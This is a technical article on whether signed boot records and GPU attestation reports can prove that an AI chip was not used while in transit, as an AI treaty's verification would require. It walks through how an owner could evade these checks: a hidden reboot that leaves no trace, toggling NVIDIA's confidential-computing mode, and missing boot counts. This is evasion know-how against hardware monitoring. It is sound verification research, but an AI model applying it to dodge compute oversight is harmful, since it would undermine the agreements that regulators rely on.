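# Signed boot records and remote attestation logs as proof that an AI chip stayed off in transit

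## What has to be proved, and what are boot records and attestation?

Many computers can produce an attestation report, which is a signed statement about the software they started with. During start-up, a protected component collects a hash of each piece of firmware and software, and it later signs the collection for anyone who asks. Companies use these reports to check that a rented server runs the code they expect. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, now produce them too, so the reports might also serve as evidence that a chip did nothing for a period of time.

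For example, inspectors check a GPU at site A and watch an operator switch it off. It then spends two weeks in trucks and warehouses before a second team checks it at site B. An agreement forbids anyone to use it on the way. The transit interval is the time between the last check at dispatch and the first check at receipt. The owner claims dormancy, meaning that nobody booted the chip or gave it any work during that interval. The owner is the prover, and the inspectorate, which has no reason to take the owner's word, is the verifier. If the chip spent ten of the fourteen days in an undeclared server hall, it may look exactly as it would if it had stayed in a crate.

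### Three claims of different strength

"The chip stayed off" can mean any of three things:

1. No boot: nobody powered the chip and let it start.
2. No workload: the chip may have started, but it computed nothing for anyone.
3. No workload large enough to matter: whatever it computed was too small to count under the agreement.

Each claim implies the ones after it, since a GPU that has not booted cannot run anything. The later claims do not imply the earlier ones. For example, if a technician powers up a server to check whether it survived a fall, the first claim becomes false but the third remains true.

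The third would matter for most agreements, and its size depends on the shipment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. The paper calculates that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, need 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. On the same assumptions, one H100 running for a fortnight performs about 1.2 × 10^21 operations, an eighth of the amount that would trigger monitoring. In the same fortnight, about 84 chips would reach 10^23, the draft's ceiling for further training of existing models, and about 835 chips, or a little over a hundred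 eight-GPU servers, would reach 10^24.

So one stray GPU hardly matters for training, but a large consignment could. The number of chips needed would be somewhat higher in practice, because the calculation leaves no time for driving and assumes that someone networks the chips properly. It also leaves out inference (running finished models), which these thresholds do not count.

Boot evidence is meant to prove the first claim, although the third matters most. Hardware can record a start as a distinct event, and proof that none occurred would establish all three claims. But if a record shows only that one unexplained start occurred, the verifier cannot tell whether the chip ran a five-minute test or ten days of training.

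### Why anyone wants evidence about a chip in a crate

Much of the work on verifying AI agreements concerns data centers that their owners have declared, but chips can be moved out of them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking the chips themselves over hunting for secret facilities, because training can be spread across many sites that act as one, covert data centers may be hard to detect, and the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They would first locate the chips and then monitor them with inspections and cameras, mainly to stop declared chips from leaving. Those cameras cannot watch a chip that has left with permission and is in transit.

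In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also make it a subgoal to verify that no actor has hidden data centers, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations. They are concerned with thousands of chips running for months. A single two-week trip falls below that scale, and only very large or repeated shipments would approach it.

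The margin can be smaller than that. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) roughly estimates that if the operator of a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10^15 operations a second, concealed 1% of its capacity, the concealed part would reach MIRI's upper threshold in about 100 days. The example concerns chips at their declared location, but 100 such chips in transit could perform the same amount of computation if someone plugged them in.

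Export control is a nearer-term reason. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that report their location so that owners can show they have not diverted them to restricted buyers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, treats export checks as a place to test mechanisms that broader AI agreements could later adopt. Location evidence narrows down where a chip could have run, but it doesn't show whether the chip ran.

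A limited search of the literature turned up no method for proving that an AI chip stayed off in transit, though one may well exist. The closest thing is the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its Article V requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, approval by the coalition's technical body, and an opportunity for inspectors to observe. For international transfers, the sender and receiver must also coordinate routing, custody and receipt with that body. Under Article VII, if the technical body cannot verify well enough how hardware is being used, the owner must power it off, and inspectors or another approved mechanism must continually verify that it stays off.

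Together, the two articles nearly amount to a rule that chips must stay off during shipment. An inspector could travel with the shipment to verify this. The draft leaves it to the technical body to approve any cheaper mechanism, and names none for use in transit.

### Secure boot and measured boot

A computer starts in stages. Code in read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware, the firmware loads a bootloader, the bootloader loads the operating system kernel, and applications start last. Each stage can check the next one before handing over control.

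Secure boot verifies the next stage before running it, typically by checking its signature, and halts if the check fails. In measured boot, each stage takes a measurement of the next one, which is a cryptographic hash such as a SHA-256 digest. It stores the hash in a protected place and then runs the next stage whatever the hash is. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes secure boot as a chain of trust and measured boot as a chain of measurements. Many machines use both.

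Secure boot does little to stop someone from using a GPU diverted for ten days during shipment. It blocks unsigned code, but the vendor's own signed firmware and driver also work at another location. Measured boot at least leaves a record of what started. People usually use that record to check that the right software started, but the inspector at site B needs to know whether any software started at all.

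Both techniques start from a root of trust, which nothing earlier has checked. It is usually fixed boot code and a key burned into the silicon, and the rest of the evidence depends on it behaving correctly.

### The extend rule and the event log

On a typical server the protected place is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip or its equivalent in firmware. It keeps measurements in a set of registers, and software cannot write to those registers directly. Software can only ask the TPM to extend one. Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, give the rule, in which H is a hash function and || joins two strings end to end:

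new register = H(old register || measurement)

Suppose a register starts at R0 and three boot stages contribute the measurements m1, m2 and m3. The register becomes R1 = H(R0 || m1), then R2 = H(R1 || m2), then R3 = H(R2 || m3). R3 has a fixed length (32 bytes with SHA-256) and depends on all three measurements and their order, so swapping m1 and m2 changes it. *BootKeeper*, a 2019 paper on boot firmware, relies on this property and notes that only the same measurements in the same order will reproduce a given value.

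This stops malicious software from hiding that it ran. By the time a rogue third stage gains control, the second stage has already folded m3 into the register. The rogue code can add more measurements, but it has no practical way to find ones that would produce the value an honest boot would have given. *Citizen Electronic Identities using TPM 2.0* (2014) points out that the only other way to change a register is to reset it to its initial value. Powering off and starting again does this.

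A hash does not reveal its inputs, so the system also keeps an event log, which lists the measurements and adds details that help to interpret them. According to Lacko and Švenda, the verifier checks that the entries in the log match the hashes of known components, and that replaying the log through the extend rule produces the register values that the TPM signed. Because the TPM has little memory, the log is stored outside it and passes from the firmware to the operating system. A forger who deletes a line from the log would still have to make the remaining lines produce the same register value, which the hash function prevents.

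A data-center GPU does not have to rely on the server's TPM to measure its firmware. Gloria Z describes NVIDIA's H100 as having its own attestation key and its own root of trust, which measures the GPU's firmware. This separation is useful for a shipment because someone could remove the GPU and run it in another machine, and the first server's TPM would not record it.

### The attestation report

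A remote party has no good reason to trust a server's register values until something signs them and someone else checks the signature. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for that exchange. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, approved it for publication. Five of the roles it defines matter here.

| Role in RFC 9334 | What it does | In the shipment |
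|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces claims about itself, the "evidence" | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign | The chip's maker, through a certificate for its key |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that acceptable evidence should match | Usually the maker again |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence under a policy | The inspectorate's software |
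| Relying party | Acts on the result | The official who accepts the shipment or opens an inquiry |

One organization may hold several roles. An inspectorate would probably hold the last two, so "verifier" covers both from here on. The table has no row for the prover, because the attester is the device and the prover is its owner. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may trust machines on its own premises and distrust those that others own. In the shipment, the party with a motive to tamper may have the chip for the whole two weeks.

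At site B, the inspector's computer generates a nonce, a fresh random number, and sends it to the GPU. The GPU signs the nonce together with its measurements, using a key that the maker's certificate ties to that chip. The inspector's computer checks the certificate and the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with the reference values, which are the known-good hashes for approved firmware. A report saved last month fails the nonce check because its signature covers a different number.

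The nonce proves that the device signed the values after the inspector drew the number, but it does not show when the device started up. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the signed values may be much older than the signature, and give the example of a device that stores values from its start-up until it has a network connection and receives a nonce. A signed timestamp could help date the start-up, but the attesting part of the device needs a clock it can trust, and many protected environments have access only to a clock outside their own boundary.

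### Records on the device and logs elsewhere

A start can leave a trace on the device itself or in a log that someone else keeps. The device's registers and event log describe only the current start, but some storage keeps its contents when the power is off. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) presents a prototype that authenticates and measures attached components during start-up, then uses the extend rule to record the results in a region of the TPM's non-volatile memory that nobody can erase. On-chip workload logs would also be records on the device, but Baker and colleagues list them among the options that still have unsolved technical problems.

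An attestation log, by contrast, is kept by a verifier or remote service and holds the reports that party requested and received. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM, remarks that a verifier does nothing for security if it files attestations where nobody checks them.

If someone boots the GPU in a warehouse on day five with the network cable unplugged, the boot code still takes its measurements without any request, so the device may keep a trace. The remote log gains no entry, because nobody asked for a report and none arrived. The owner can't tamper with the remote log, which sits on the verifier's machines, but has custody of the device and everything stored in it during transit. The owner, who has to prove that the chip stayed off, therefore holds the record that is more likely to reveal a hidden start.

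## What can a report made on arrival say about the time before it?

A device can keep a trace of a hidden start, but on a server with an ordinary TPM the measurements last only until the power goes off. When the inspector at site B boots the machine and asks for an attestation report, the register values in the report cover only the current boot. If the owner ran the machine for ten days on the way, unplugging it erased the measurements from that time.

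### What disappears at power-off

The extend rule needs a known starting value. A tutorial by tpm2-software, an open-source project that maintains TPM tools, shows registers that contain only zeros before the first measurement. A few others start as all ones.

Powering on or rebooting returns the registers to these values. Waking from hibernation does too, because the firmware runs again and measures everything afresh. But when the machine wakes from sleep, the firmware skips its start-up work and the TPM restores the values it saved. This doesn't matter for the shipment, because inspectors watched the operator switch the machine off at dispatch.

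Cutting the power also erases the event log. Linux presents the log as an ordinary file, but reads it from a table in working memory that the firmware filled during the current boot. The firmware starts a new table at the next boot. The operating system can copy the log to a disk, but the owner controls the disk and can wipe it.

The reset helps with the usual purpose of attestation. It makes every untampered boot end in the same register value, so a verifier can compare that value with a stored reference. If the registers kept their values between boots, the expected value would change each time.

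### Three boots with the same firmware

Suppose the machine boots three times. Inspectors boot it at dispatch on day 0, the owner secretly boots it on day 2 and trains a model until day 12, and inspectors at site B boot it on day 14. It runs the same firmware, bootloader and kernel each time, with measurements m1, m2 and m3. Each boot applies the extend rule three times, which turns a register value x into F(x):

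F(x) = H(H(H(x || m1) || m2) || m3)

The dispatch boot starts from the value R0 and ends with F(R0). The operator switches the machine off, and the hidden boot on day 2 also starts from R0 and ends with F(R0). The owner cuts the power on day 12, and the receipt boot does the same. The inspector at site B sends a nonce n, and the TPM signs n together with F(R0).

| Event | Register if the machine stayed off | Register if the owner ran it |
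|---|---|---|
| Dispatch boot, day 0 | F(R0) | F(R0) |
| Hidden boot, days 2 to 12 | No boot | F(R0), which nobody asks to see |
| Receipt boot, day 14 | F(R0) | F(R0) |
| Message signed at receipt | n and F(R0) | n and F(R0) |

The last row is the same in both columns whichever nonce n the inspector chooses, so no analysis of the nonce and registers can tell the two histories apart. A stronger hash function or a longer signing key would not change this.

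The owner could also have loaded a modified kernel during the hidden boot. The register would then have held a different value for ten days, but nobody would have requested a report in that time. The owner would only have needed to restore the approved kernel before the inspection.

If the register kept its value through power-off, it would hold F(F(R0)) after an honest trip and F(F(F(R0))) after the hidden run. An inspector who knew the three measurements could start from the dispatch value, apply F until the result matched, and count the boots. The inspector can't do this because the register resets. The same reasoning applies to a GPU that measures its own firmware, if it begins those measurements afresh at each start.

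### What the nonce limits

The nonce n shows only that the report was signed after the inspector drew n. If the machine powers on at 9:50, and the inspector draws n at 10:00 and receives the report at 10:01, the registers cover those eleven minutes but don't show whether the machine ran during the two weeks before 9:50.

Drawing the nonce earlier would make the report weaker evidence. If inspectors gave the owner a nonce at dispatch and collected the report at site B, the owner could have produced the report at any time during the fortnight.

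*On reporting of the time of attestation measurements* (Kruus and Challener, 2015) addresses the gap between taking measurements and reporting them. It describes a "reboot attack", in which someone exploits this gap by putting a machine into the correct state only when an attestation is due. The hidden run in the table is a reboot attack carried out by the owner.

### Dating the measurements

Their remedy, "provably dated measurements", uses a tick counter in the TPM. Challener and Kruus (2011), in *System and Method for Measuring Staleness of Attestation Measurements*, a patent application, had already described how such a scheme could work with the older TPM 1.2 design:

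1. At power-up the TPM sets its tick counter to zero and draws a 20-byte random number, the tick nonce. The counter then rises at a fixed rate.
2. Software on the machine asks the TPM for a tick stamp, which is a signature over the current count, the tick nonce, a nonce supplied from outside and any other data the caller wants to include.
3. The software hashes the tick stamp, extends the hash into a register and records the details in the log.
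4. When a verifier asks for a report, the machine also supplies a new tick stamp. The verifier subtracts the recorded count from the new one and converts the difference into seconds.

Extending tick hashes into a register also dates the other measurements there, because the extend rule fixes their order. In one of the application's examples, the machine extends tick hashes at counts 50, 100 and 300, with software measurements in between. The measurements between the last two hashes were taken between ticks 100 and 300, so if the count is now 1,000, they are 700 to 900 ticks old. This subtraction works only within one power cycle, so the verifier must also check that the stamps carry the same tick nonce.

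The tick nonce also helps with what the application calls the "reboot in the middle" problem, in which an attacker compromises a computer after it passes attestation, uses it, and reboots it into the approved state before the next check. Because the TPM draws a new tick nonce at power-up, the reports before and after the attack carry different nonces. Faking the stamp from the bad boot would not hide the attack, since the verifier compares only the nonces from the two good boots.

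Checking for a changed tick nonce works well for a server that should stay on, where any change needs explaining, but not for a chip that should stay off. The operator switches the machine off at site A and an inspector starts it at site B, so the tick nonce changes even if there was no hidden run. Because the nonces are random, the inspector cannot work out how many others came between the two values.

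The tick count is not much more useful. If the owner left the machine running from day 2 until the inspection, the count would show twelve days of continuous operation. But the owner can turn the machine off before the inspector arrives. When the inspector turns it on, the count shows only that it started a few minutes ago, which the inspector already knows.

IETF's *TUDA* (2022), an Internet-Draft, describes a way to date attestations without a nonce. A distributor with a trusted clock issues time-stamp tokens, which devices can use to build audit logs of their current and past states. Such a log could give believable dates for boots that the device recorded, but it would not expose a hidden run if the owner kept the machine away from the distributor and discarded any log it made.

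### Changes made and undone between two checks

Research on small embedded devices has studied a problem closer to the inspector's. *CASU* (2022) describes a limitation common to remote attestation techniques, which give no information about a device's software between two consecutive checks. Malware can arrive after one check, run, then erase itself and restore the original software before the next. Researchers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem.

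*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) describes an attack on sensors that measure energy use across a city. An attacker changes the sensors' software so that they send false readings, then restores the proper software just before the daily or monthly check. Surprise checks may not help, because malware that detects an incoming request can erase itself before the device answers.

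The paper defines security against this attack as a game. The verifier picks a time t0. The attacker then controls all the software on the device until the verifier sends a challenge. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts its answer as showing the expected code M, even though the program memory differed from M at some moment since t0. A scheme is secure if every feasible attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

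This becomes the dormancy question if t0 is the moment of dispatch and the owner wins when the inspector accepts the report even though the chip has been on at some point since dispatch.

RATA adds a small hardware monitor that watches for writes to program memory. Whenever the code changes, the monitor updates a protected record called the latest modification time. Software can read this record, but the device resets if software tries to write to it. The attestation covers the record, so an attacker cannot alter its value in the report without invalidating the cryptographic check.

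One of RATA's two versions requires a secure clock synchronized with the verifier's. The monitor copies the time into the record at each change, and the verifier checks that the recorded time is earlier than t0. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) points out that small devices usually lack such a clock and that synchronizing clocks securely is hard.

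The other version needs no clock on the device and uses the verifier's challenges as dates. Suppose the record holds challenge 17 from an earlier check. If nobody changes the code, the answer to challenge 18 still contains 17. If malware is then installed and removed before challenge 19 arrives, the monitor writes 19 into the record before the device computes its answer. The verifier learns that someone changed the code after check 18, but not exactly when.

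The device must authenticate each request, or an attacker could send it an old challenge and restore the old record. The challenges must also never repeat. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon note that replacing the challenge with a single "modified" bit would let an attacker defeat the scheme within two requests, because the bit can't show whether a change is new or old.

The protection needs little extra hardware. The prototype extends an open-source version of a Texas Instruments microcontroller. The version with a clock, including the attestation design underneath it, needs 1.4% more logic cells and 1.4% more hardware registers than the unmodified processor. The clockless version needs 3.8% and 4.8% more. Checks can also become faster, because a verifier that already knows the code only has to check the 32-byte record. With 4 kilobytes of program memory, this cuts the time about tenfold.

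Those percentages describe processors that run at 1 to 16 megahertz, and a similar circuit would take up a negligible part of a data-center GPU. Deciding what the circuit should monitor is harder. These microcontrollers can run code only from program memory, so a circuit monitoring that memory detects every program anyone installs. But a GPU receives its workload from the host computer each time it runs, and its nearest equivalent to program memory is the storage that holds its firmware.

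An owner who wants ten days of training has no reason to change the firmware, because the vendor's signed version will run the job. A record of modifications would then correctly show no changes. By the game's definition, no attack took place, because the memory equaled M throughout. *CASU* has the same limitation. It blocks every change to program memory except authorized updates, but authorized code can still run at any time.

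Both versions of RATA also update the record at every start, reset or reboot, because an attacker with physical access could reprogram the memory through a cable, which requires restarting the device. A hidden run on day 2 would therefore change the record even if the code stayed the same. But the record holds only one entry. When the inspector starts the device at site B, the monitor replaces the entry from day 2 with a new one, so the inspector sees the same thing as after a trip with no hidden run.

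Keeping one earlier entry would fix this in the version with a clock. If the chip stayed off in transit, the last two entries would be the starts at dispatch and receipt. If it was secretly run, even several times, the entry before receipt would show the most recent hidden run. However, the clock would have to keep running without main power, and the prototype's clock counts processor cycles, so it stops when the processor is off.

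RATA's guarantees also hold only if no one carries out invasive attacks on the hardware, such as altering components or inducing faults. That assumption is reasonable for malware that arrives over a network, but weaker for an owner who has the device for two weeks.

### What has to survive the journey

The registers, the tick nonce and RATA's record cannot show whether there was an earlier boot, because the receipt boot gives each of them a value that does not depend on it. The registers start again from R0, the TPM draws a new random number for the nonce, and the monitor overwrites the old entry in RATA's record.

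To expose a hidden start, the device needs a value that survives power-off, changes at every start and is covered by the report's signature. Each new value must also be computed from the previous one. Let s be the value at dispatch, which the inspectors store in signed form, and let each start replace the current value x with g(x). The report made on arrival then contains g(s) if the device stayed off in transit and g(g(s)) if it was secretly started once, so the inspector can tell the two cases apart.

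The value must never repeat. A bit that flips at each start would reveal one hidden run but not two, because the second run would flip it back. A number that rises by one at each start avoids this if it cannot wrap around. So does a hash computed from its own previous value, as F would be if the register kept its contents.

The owner must also be unable to prevent the update or restore an old value, so the update has to happen before any software the owner controls runs, in storage that such software cannot rewrite. The obvious candidate is the reset count that TPM 2.0 chips already include in the reports they sign.

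## What does a data-center GPU's attestation report contain?

The reset count in a TPM covers only the server it is in, so it would miss a run in which the owner moved the GPU to another machine. The inspector would therefore want a similar value in the report that the GPU signs. NVIDIA's published list of GPU claims has no boot count, but the list describes the output of NVIDIA's verification software, which may leave out some of the data the GPU signed.

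In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) examined how NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper-generation GPU, starts up and attests. Because NVIDIA publishes only part of the design, they modified its open-source kernel driver to log traffic between the server and GPU, intercepted calls to closed-source libraries, and checked their findings against NVIDIA's patents.

### How an H100 starts

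Several small processors inside an H100 have to start before it can run any work. Gu and colleagues take their order from a forum post by an NVIDIA engineer:

1. An external root of trust, if the board has one, checks the firmware of the next processor. It is a separate Microchip controller.
2. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts from read-only boot code, which checks the same firmware again.
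3. The GPU System Processor (GSP) starts next. It manages the GPU's resources and takes commands from the driver.
4. The Secure Processor (SEC2) starts last. In confidential-computing mode it verifies signed commands, decrypts incoming data and wipes memory.

The GSP cannot start without a server, because its firmware comes with NVIDIA's driver. The driver places two signed images in the server's memory and then sends the FSP the address of the first image, along with the hashes, public keys and signatures needed to check it. The FSP copies that image, verifies its signature and lets it run. The first image then loads and verifies the second, which the GSP starts running.

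A GPU in a crate therefore can't train a model by itself, but its owner can run it without the original server. A boot count could be raised at either of two points in the startup sequence. The FSP finishes starting before the driver sends it anything, so if it raised the count then, the owner's software couldn't stop it. But that count would probably also rise if someone powered the card briefly. A count raised when the GSP starts would require a driver, so it would come closer to recording actual use.

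Gu and colleagues could not follow every step, because the firmware is closed. Their tools could not observe the handoff from the GSP to SEC2, which happens inside the GPU. They also could not determine which processor produces the attestation report, because NVIDIA staff said in a talk that the FSP does, while NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 doing it. Gu and colleagues consider the question unimportant for protecting a customer's data, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It could matter for a boot count, because the processor that assembles the report would need a trustworthy way to read the count.

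They also read all 16 megabytes of the GPU's main register space, four bytes at a time. With confidential-computing mode off, about 333,000 of the roughly 4.2 million reads (7.94%) returned a nonzero value, compared with 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA does not document most of these registers, so one of them could hold a count of the GPU's starts without outsiders knowing. But a value read this way has no signature, so an inspector would have to trust the server that read it.

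### The keys behind the signature

NVIDIA burns a private key, the device identity key, into fuses in each H100 during manufacturing. According to NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), the company keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private one.

The GPU signs its reports with a separate attestation key, which it derives at startup from its fused secret and measurements of certain firmware. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

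To check a report, the verifier follows a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies two, for its attestation key and its identity. The driver supplies the other three, for the factory system that provisioned the chip, the GPU model and NVIDIA's root authority. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy so a compromised driver cannot substitute a false one. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

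According to Nertney, the GPU generates the attestation key deterministically at each full chip reset. If u is the fused secret, f the firmware measurements and D the derivation function, then:

attestation key = D(u, f)

If the firmware is the same at dispatch, during a hidden run and at receipt, the GPU derives the same key D(u, f) all three times. If the owner used another signed firmware version during the run, the key would change to D(u, f′), but restoring the original firmware would bring back D(u, f). The key at arrival can therefore reveal a firmware change that is still in place, but not an extra start.

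If the GPU also fed a boot count c into the derivation, the key would change at every boot. The verifier couldn't work out which count had produced a given key because it doesn't know u, so the certificate would also have to include c.

### The exchange and the 64 records

The GPU and the server exchange this evidence using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard that lets one component in a computer authenticate another and request its measurements. On an H100, the kernel driver sends the request with the verifier's nonce, and the GSP returns the signed measurements.

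Google Cloud, whose attestation service also accepts NVIDIA GPU reports, describes the raw report as an SPDM request and response. The driver and the GPU also use SPDM to establish a shared secret, from which they derive the keys that encrypt their later traffic.

According to Gu and colleagues, the report contains 64 measurement records and an "opaque" block, whose layout the standard leaves to the manufacturer. Each record contains a code for the type of measurement, a size, and a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The opaque block includes the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware in the card's flash memory.

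The verifier uses these versions to download two reference integrity manifests, which are signed lists of acceptable measurements. One covers the driver release and the other covers the VBIOS. The verifier checks the signatures on both manifests and compares the records with the listed values. If a value doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

Because of this comparison, a boot count could only be in a record with no reference value or in an entry in the opaque block. Any record that a manifest covers must show one of the listed values after every approved start, so it can't hold a count that changes with each start.

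Some records have no reference values. The H100 also measures security events, error triggers and policies that the user sets, and NVIDIA cannot list the right values for a user's policies in advance. For the controllers that guard other server components, NVIDIA's documents exclude device-specific measurements from the reference lists. A boot count would be device-specific, since two identical servers can have different counts. The absence of a boot count from a manifest is therefore weak evidence that the report has none.

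NVIDIA's manifests for the GPU give the records generic names, such as "Measurement_1", without saying which component each one covers. For the company's network cards, however, *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains what individual records contain. Record 15, for example, is a 48-byte hash of updatable firmware, and record 17 contains the device's vendor and model numbers. A similar table for the GPU would let an inspectorate see at once whether any record depends on how many times the GPU has started.

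### What the published claims leave out

After checking a report, NVIDIA's software produces a list of claims for the party relying on the result. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* documents three versions of the list. Version 3.0 has 31 detailed claims for a GPU, most of which record the verifier's own checks, such as whether a certificate has expired or a manifest was available to download.

Several others correspond to standard claims in RFC 9711, the IETF's specification for attestation tokens. The specification also defines optional claims about when and how often a device has started.

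| Information | Standard claim in RFC 9711 | NVIDIA GPU claims 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the device | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware model | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the device enforces authorized boot software | Yes | Yes, as secure-boot status |
| Debug status | Yes | Yes, enabled or disabled |
| Result of comparing measurements | Yes | Yes, success or fail |
| Time since the last start | Yes, as uptime | No |
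| Number of starts | Yes, as a boot count | No |
| Random value drawn at each start | Yes, as a boot seed | No |
| Location | Yes | No |

The claims in NVIDIA's report would let the inspector confirm that the right chip has arrived with approved firmware. Nertney writes that hardware vendors' checks give buyers confidence that any meaningful modification during shipping would have left detectable signs. But a training run can use NVIDIA's signed firmware unchanged, so every claim in version 3.0 can be the same whether the chip spent ten days training or in a crate.

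This list has no boot count, but the GPU may still sign one, because the list is a summary. It reports the comparison of measurements only as "success" or "fail", without reproducing the records, and it can also omit an opaque-block entry that the software never reads.

The public descriptions of the opaque block do not settle the question. Gu and colleagues say that it identifies the driver and firmware, but it could also contain other data. NVIDIA's attestation software has an error code for a required entry that is missing from the block, so the block consists of separate entries, some of which the software needs. NVIDIA publishes the software's source code, which an inspectorate could use to find out which entries the software reads, but not what the skipped entries mean.

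The external root of trust may supply a second report. NVIDIA's *cuda.bindings.nvml.ConfComputeGpuAttestationReport* documents a driver programming interface that reserves 8,192 bytes for the GPU's report and 4,096 for a separate report from the Microchip controller, with a flag for whether the separate report is present. A boot count could be in either report.

An inspectorate could investigate this without access to the firmware. It could start a GPU, request two reports a few minutes apart, cut the power, start the GPU again with the same firmware and settings, and request two more. The nonces and signatures would differ in all four. The remaining differences would be informative:

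- A number that rose by one between the two starts could be a boot count.
- A value that stayed the same during each start but changed between them could be a boot seed.
- A number that grew between reports from the same start could be an uptime.

If nothing else changed, that model probably does not sign any of these values under that firmware version. The inspectorate would need to repeat the test after each firmware update, because an update could add or remove a field.

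### Switching confidential computing off

The attestation report is part of confidential-computing mode, in which the GPU encrypts its traffic with the server and blocks outside access to most of its memory. Nertney describes three settings for the H100. "On" turns on all the protections. "DevTools" keeps the encryption but lets developers use tools that measure performance. "Off" is ordinary operation without the protections.

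The server's administrator can change the setting with a command from the host or through the server's separate management controller. The GPU stores the setting in a memory chip on the card that keeps its contents without power, and applies it at the next reset. During that reset, the GPU also wipes its memory and registers before handing control to the user.

So far NVIDIA has supported GPU attestation only on confidential-computing systems. An H100 in ordinary operation can therefore run any workload the owner chooses without producing a report that NVIDIA's tools would accept. In the two-week shipment, the owner could switch confidential-computing mode off on day 2, train until day 12, switch it back on and reset the GPU. The inspector would find the same setting as at dispatch. The reset would also have cleared the GPU's working memory, as cutting the power normally does.

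Confidential computing is meant to keep the people who operate a server from reading or altering a customer's work. The threat model that Gu and colleagues describe assumes an attacker who can control the host's operating system, replace the card's firmware, intercept traffic or physically remove the GPU. During the shipment, the owner is both customer and operator, so nothing in the GPU's security design is meant to prevent a hidden run, even though it would violate the agreement.

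Performance is a weak reason to leave confidential computing off. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs with it on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. With a good configuration, turning it on made running trained models 1–3% slower and training on all eight GPUs 10–13% slower. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and they did not test security or attestation.

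An agreement could require NVIDIA to sell GPUs that run only in confidential-computing mode, and these figures suggest that the overhead would be tolerable. Each of these GPUs could then attest at any time. This would not expose the hidden run, because the owner could train in that mode without requesting a report.

### Workloads and the "driver" measurement

The measurement records cover the GPU's firmware and configuration. They do not identify any program that ran on the GPU or any model trained on it, because the server sends programs to the GPU only after start-up and the report does not list past jobs.

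The server's processor can add some information through its own attestation. Confidential computing on an NVIDIA GPU requires a protected virtual machine on the server, and the processor can sign a measurement of the software in that machine at launch. As Asad and Grunseid explain, a remote party checks this signed measurement together with the GPU's report. The measurement can identify a single fixed program in the virtual machine, but it doesn't cover a job that a general operating system downloads after launch. In both cases the measurement describes the virtual machine running now, so at site B it would describe the inspector's own test.

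One of the two manifests covers the driver, but NVIDIA's attestation doesn't directly check the kernel driver on the server. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reports that verification still passed after they compiled and loaded a modified kernel driver. A reply explains that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it.

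NVIDIA could add a workload log to the kernel driver, but the owner could then load a version without the log, and the GPU's report would still pass verification. The verifier would have to check the driver through the server's attestation, or NVIDIA would have to put the log in firmware that the GPU measures.

### What NVIDIA's attestation service would record

A customer can have NVIDIA check a report through the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Nertney describes the exchange as follows:

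1. The customer's software draws a nonce of at least 128 bits and obtains a signed report from the GPU.
2. It sends the report, the certificates and the nonce to NRAS.
3. NRAS checks the certificates and the signature, downloads the reference values and compares the measurements.
4. It returns a signed token with the resulting claims, which the customer can show to someone else.

NRAS keeps the nonce in memory for 24 hours, together with a hash of the public key in the device's certificate. If the same server instance receives that nonce from the same device again, it rejects the request. This check protects against replayed reports, but the stored record would be of little use as an archive. Even if the owner attested the GPU through NRAS on day 2, the record would expire on day 3, eleven days before the inspection.

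Nertney's account dates from July 2023, when the feature was in early access, and NVIDIA may now keep longer request logs for other reasons. To use such logs, an inspectorate would need NVIDIA to commit to what it records, how long it keeps the records, and how it identifies each GPU. The customer also receives a token for each successful check, but an owner hiding a run is unlikely to hand one over.

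Some requests reach NRAS through other companies. Intel's attestation service, for example, checks the evidence from an Intel processor itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. A log at NRAS could therefore include GPUs whose owners never contacted NVIDIA directly. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a token.

Customers can also use NVIDIA's local verifier, which compares the measurements on their own machine, so NRAS receives no report to log. The local verifier normally still contacts NVIDIA to download manifests and check whether certificates remain valid. A manifest request reveals a firmware or driver version that many GPUs share, but a certificate check could reveal more because each GPU has its own identity certificate.

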